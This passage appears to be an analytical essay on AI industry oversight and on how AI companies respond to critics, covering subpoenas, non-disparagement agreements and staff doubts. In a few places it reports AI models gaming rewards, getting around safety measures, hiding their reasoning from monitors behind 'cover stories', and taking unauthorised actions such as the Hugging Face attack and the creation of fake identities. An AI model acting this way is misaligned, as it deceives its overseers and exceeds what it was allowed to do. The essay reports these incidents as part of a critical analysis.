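Hassabis bases his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry pays for FINRA and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI version would begin with voluntary reviews before release, and passing them could later become a condition for selling a model. Thomas (2026) had proposed a similar body in April and lists Bessent among the supporters. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic were still arguing in September for industry-developed standards alongside government oversight.

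An outside body could reduce delay by hiring experts at industry salaries and updating its tests quickly. Its staff and rules would also make it harder for a politician to punish one company. The Cato Institute (2026) suggests that the body could accredit evaluators to test models before release, monitor them afterwards and audit the companies' risk management. If the body charged every company a fee and assigned the evaluators itself, evaluators would not depend for future contracts on the companies they review.

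But the evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole. Companies might judge each other's models leniently because they expect the same treatment, or agree on tests that a newcomer would struggle to pass. Government supervision matters most for preventing this. Almost every leading American developer already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates their work on risk. An article in Lawfare points out that the forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. Without these, a new standards body would have no more power than the forum over a company that chose to ignore it.

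A standards body made up of AI companies is better suited to checking whether a safeguard works than to deciding how much risk the public should accept. Its members all want to sell models, so they share an interest in a high limit on acceptable risk. A legislature or public agency could set that limit and leave the testing to the standards body. The agency would also need the power to reject the body's rules and repeat some of its tests, and the people at risk would need seats on the body's board that the companies don't fill.

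## How the industry receives its critics

An AI company can respond to criticism in five ways, and it often combines several of them.

| Response | What happens to the criticism | How the response can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and change | The company removes the fault | It may fix only the part that became public |
| Answer on the facts | Readers learn whether the criticism was right | A good answer on a small point can leave the main one standing |
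| Acknowledge without changing | The company agrees, but the fault remains | Agreement can sound like a remedy |
| Question the critic | Attention moves from the claim to the person | Even a biased or unqualified critic may be right |
| Raise the cost of speaking | Fewer people criticise | Silence can look like approval |

### Answers on the facts

Some criticism is wrong and deserves a rebuttal. In 2025 an essay on LessWrong argued that Anthropic's founders had sped up the development of dangerous AI while claiming to put safety first. It listed Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, among the company's first backers. Another early investor replied that FTX had not joined the first funding round and had bought $500 million of non-voting shares later. The correction was fair, but the essay's main argument did not depend on it.

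In the same discussion, a commenter complained that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had been late in appointing directors. An Anthropic employee answered that the trust had no deadline, and that the commenter seemed to be counting from the first day it could legally appoint anyone. All five board seats were full by then. This was a good rebuttal because it made the complaint narrower and more accurate. The commenter admitted to sloppy wording but still found the long delay worrying.

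The employee's answer to the essay as a whole was less helpful. The employee said that many of the factual claims were wrong and that two of the people cited were unreliable, but lacked the time and energy to go through the claims. Instead, the employee gave a personal assurance that they strongly disagreed with the essay and would otherwise have been ready to quit and speak out years ago. This is weak evidence, because people have many reasons to stay in a well-paid job, and outsiders cannot see the private information behind the employee's confidence.

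But the employee also named some grounds for quitting, such as a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, or misleading the public about it. Outsiders can compare such a statement with later events. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, another commenter asked what could still count as a violation if the company can rewrite the policy whenever it becomes too burdensome.

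### Agreement without a remedy

On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a long post on social media. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. In Coxon's view, Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no competitor would act as responsibly.

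In its official answer, reported by City AM, Anthropic emphasised its safeguards, citing its tests for dangerous abilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. It also said it would support a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace its releases.

This did not answer Coxon's main objection, which was to a race towards future models that improve themselves. Tests of today's models do not show that such a race is safe. The policy offers little reassurance either, because it now promises a delay only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, a condition that is unlikely to hold in a close race.

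Two of Anthropic's own researchers answered Coxon more directly. Evan Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks wrote that worry among employees increased with seniority, and that researchers had only methods to "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both know the state of this research first-hand, so their remarks are good evidence that the problem is unsolved.

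Hubinger puts the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, which is high but not eccentric. Nolan compares his estimate with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster from humanity losing control of advanced AI. Two senior employees could also agree publicly with a departing critic, which counts in Anthropic's favour, although Marks stressed that he was not speaking for the company.

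OpenAI was a plainer example of a company that agreed with its critics but had not yet changed. In September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it was working on a formal policy for telling the public about serious AI incidents. "Right now we don't have one, and that's the big issue," a representative named Ball said in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), adding that other companies were in the same position.

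Such an admission is more useful than a denial, and writing a sensible policy takes time. But without a deadline, critics have nothing to check. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, also accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. If Bores is right, OpenAI was resisting a legal requirement while its representatives told reporters that independent auditors should check AI companies.

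### Who counts as a serious expert

Companies and their allies can also dismiss critics as people whose opinions do not matter. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists do this. He used "boundary-work" to mean describing science in ways that set it apart from other activities and so support scientists' claims to authority or money. People may do it to expand into fields that others claim, exclude rivals, or protect their independence by blaming outsiders for any harm.

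One of Gieryn's examples is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who wanted more public support for science. The churches and the engineers both stood in his way. Tyndall stressed that science was practical and rested on observation when he contrasted it with religion, but that it was theoretical and did not need to be useful when he contrasted it with engineering. Gieryn does not accuse him of lying, because science fits both descriptions, but Tyndall chose the one that best excluded the rival he was facing.

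An AI company might describe the dangers of advanced AI as well established when it asks for regulation, then call them speculative when a critic asks it to stop training. A critic who collected both statements would have good evidence that the standard for serious expertise depends on who is speaking.

Excluding outsiders can also be partly justified. In the early 1800s the phrenologist George Combe told audiences in Edinburgh that the shape of a person's skull revealed their character. He believed that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controlled sexual activity and was larger in men. The philosopher William Hamilton took measurements and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Hamilton's rebuttal was fair, because he had tested a specific claim and Combe had retreated to a vaguer one.

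Other parts of the campaign against Combe did not test his claims. Hamilton challenged him to name one practising anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology, although most anatomists had already expressed contempt for it. Phrenologists were barred from lecture halls at the Edinburgh School of Arts, and Combe could not form a section of the national scientific association. Scientists later used some phrenological ideas in the study of the brain without admitting Combe to their community. His opponents were right about the bumps on the skull, but keeping him out of the usual places for debate made it harder to separate his mistakes from the ideas worth keeping.

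A company that questions a critic's competence fairly will point out a mistake and explain what knowledge would have prevented it. Suppose a critic takes a model's high score on a virology quiz as proof that it can help someone make a weapon. The company might answer that the quiz measures recall, while making a weapon also takes practical laboratory skill. The critic can check that claim or ask a virologist about it. If the company answers only that the critic has never worked at an AI company, it has not identified a mistake.

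Readers can also check whether the company applies its standard to people who agree with it. If it quotes one politician's praise for its caution but dismisses another's criticism because the critic lacks technical training, it is doing boundary-work. The same is true if no amount of learning or expert help would make the critic acceptable.

These checks apply to one claim at a time and cannot permanently sort people into experts and cranks. In the later book *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn looked at several disputes, including those over cold fusion and organic farming, and found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from everything else.

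### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks mostly attacked his opponents' motives rather than their competence. He was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, so he spoke with the authority of the government, but he was also a venture capitalist who had invested in technology companies.

An AI company can face the same kind of attack as its critics. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly rejected the accusation, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

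The following month Sacks broadened the charge, blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of groups funded by a few billionaires. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces this claim to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations that want strict rules or a halt to advanced AI. She estimates that a small circle of donors has spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing AI's risk to human survival.

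Readers should not treat groups that share a donor as independent sources, so it is useful to know who funds them. But shared funding does not show that the groups are wrong. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the charitable movement that many of these donors belong to, told Roytburg that the agreement of some wealthy people about a risk is no argument against it. Open Philanthropy, the largest of the funders, replied that it also supports scientific progress and that leaders across the political spectrum share its concern.

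As evidence that the money had changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of donations. Adelstein also observes that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not extinction. If the donors had created the public's fears, those fears would probably be more like the donors' own.

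### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed documents from at least seven non-profits that had criticised the company, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). A subpoena lets a party to a lawsuit get evidence from people outside the case. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company, and OpenAI suspected that he was behind some of its critics.

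One group OpenAI subpoenaed was the Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that the group and Johnston each got a 15-page subpoena. OpenAI asked who had funded the group, when and how much, and requested all its documents and communications about OpenAI's governance, including confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees.

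Another was Encode, which had three full-time employees and had worked on SB 53, California's AI safety law. OpenAI also asked Encode for all its communications about the law. A sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at dinner time.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas as a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon wrote that its funding was not "fully disclosed", so OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. He said the other groups also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had suggested ways to harmonise the law with other standards.

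This defence is partly sound, because money from a competitor is a serious tie and a company facing a lawsuit may reasonably ask about it. But OpenAI could have asked a much narrower question. Johnston said he would happily have told the company that Musk did not fund him, and public tax records showed that his group had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. The San Francisco Foundation received a subpoena even though it had already told OpenAI's representatives that it had no relationship with Musk.

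The request about SB 53 is the hardest to explain. Knowing whom Encode spoke to about a safety law would reveal little about who paid for its brief, but it could help a company that was trying to influence the law. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI had urged the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Calvin thought this might have exempted OpenAI from key requirements. The requests went well beyond the question Kwon said he wanted to answer, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone.

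In August 2025, before most of the publicity, a judge remarked on the scope of the evidence OpenAI was seeking and said the court was reconsidering an earlier decision to allow it. Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reports that a judge then temporarily blocked further requests about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI.

A subpoena can deter criticism even if the company's motive is innocent, because answering or fighting it is expensive. A $20,000 legal bill would have taken more than a quarter of the Midas Project's annual income but made no difference to OpenAI. Encode avoided such a bill only because its lawyers worked for free. Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, at least one because of the dispute. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by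 offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

The subpoenas did not silence these two groups. Encode refused to hand over any documents and said in October that it had heard nothing since. Calvin waited until the governor had signed SB 53 before making the matter public, so that the quarrel would not distract from the bill. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, then publicly criticised his employer, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". But journalists can only interview critics who speak up, so a group that dropped a planned report after seeing what happened to Johnston would not appear in any of these articles.

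### Agreements not to criticise

Former employees are among the best-informed critics, and a company can pay them to stay silent. Anthropic's old severance agreements barred some departing staff from criticising the company. According to a critic who spoke to former employees, the agreements also barred them from revealing that this restriction existed.

The secrecy makes the restriction more misleading. Suppose 100 people leave a company, 20 of them think it is reckless, and 15 of those 20 have signed such an agreement. The public can hear criticism from at most five. Anyone who doesn't know about the agreements may conclude that only a few disgruntled former employees have doubts.

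OpenAI had similar agreements and gave them up soon after they became public in May 2024. Anthropic did not address its own until July, when Oliver Habryka wrote about them publicly. An Anthropic co-founder then said the wording of some agreements was unclear. Habryka disputes this, citing former employees who say that the ban was explicit and that the company rejected at least one request to remove it.

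### Doubts among current staff

Current employees have more to lose than former ones and often speak only anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

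The sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and a more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety measures. The second is that developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

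Several employees also told Mills that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people who knew the models feared that the companies would put profits first.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, and many of them presumably know things that no outside critic does. Employees who own shares could also lose money if their company delayed a release. But the article does not say how many of the sources worked at either company, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Outsiders also cannot check claims about models they have never seen. An independent, anonymous survey of the companies' safety researchers would show how common these doubts are.

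OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The spokesperson added that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

The facts support Anthropic's first point. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so not selling a model does not remove the danger. The point is also inconvenient for the companies, because it gives outsiders reason to ask about a model long before there is a release to approve.

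### Whether critics changed anything

Critics publish something almost every week, so nearly every change at an AI company follows some criticism. Showing that the criticism caused the change requires evidence that the company would otherwise have acted differently or later.

The agreements not to criticise are the best example of criticism changing a company's conduct. No accident or new law seems to have forced Anthropic to act in July 2024. OpenAI's agreements had been in the news for about two months, yet Anthropic addressed its own only when a critic wrote about them. The timing suggests that public exposure prompted the change, although former employees had to supply the facts. The change required little of Anthropic and did not delay a model, so it does not show that criticism can make a company give up something valuable.

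METR may have had an even quicker effect. Anthropic amended its securities filing about the automated research threshold within days of METR's November assessment. But the company cited its own expectations and rate of progress, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to correct its filings.

The larger changes of 2026 had several possible causes. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and a person familiar with the matter said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the attack had started a broader shift in how the companies thought about safety. That summer, Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake identities online. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to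 slow automated AI development. Nolan presents the companies' pauses in training partly as a response to such staff concerns.

Outside critics had been asking for caution for years, but the companies paused within weeks of the incidents, which suggests that the incidents triggered the pause. Events also changed some politicians' views. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a new frontier model led officials to reconsider.

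Critics may still influence what a company does once an incident has persuaded it to act. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). Anthropic had used a similar arrangement for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI also had its own framework, recent incidents and a planned share offering to consider. No one can tell from the public record how much each of these contributed. It is equally hard to tell what led the companies to commit to hosting outside evaluators, since METR had already tried the idea in small pilots.

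Outside criticism can also work through the law and through staff, so these are not always rival explanations. Encode helped to bring about SB 53, which now requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to California. A company that files such a report is obeying a law that outside critics helped to write. An employee who signs a letter to management may have got the argument from an outside critic.

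Internal records would help to separate these causes. A memo that cites a critic's report as the reason for a new safeguard would be strong evidence, especially if it predates any incident or legal deadline that gave the company another reason to act. Companies rarely publish such memos, but the states suing OpenAI may be able to obtain them with subpoenas of their own. It would also help to compare companies that had the same fault, to see whether those exposed by critics fixed it sooner than the others.
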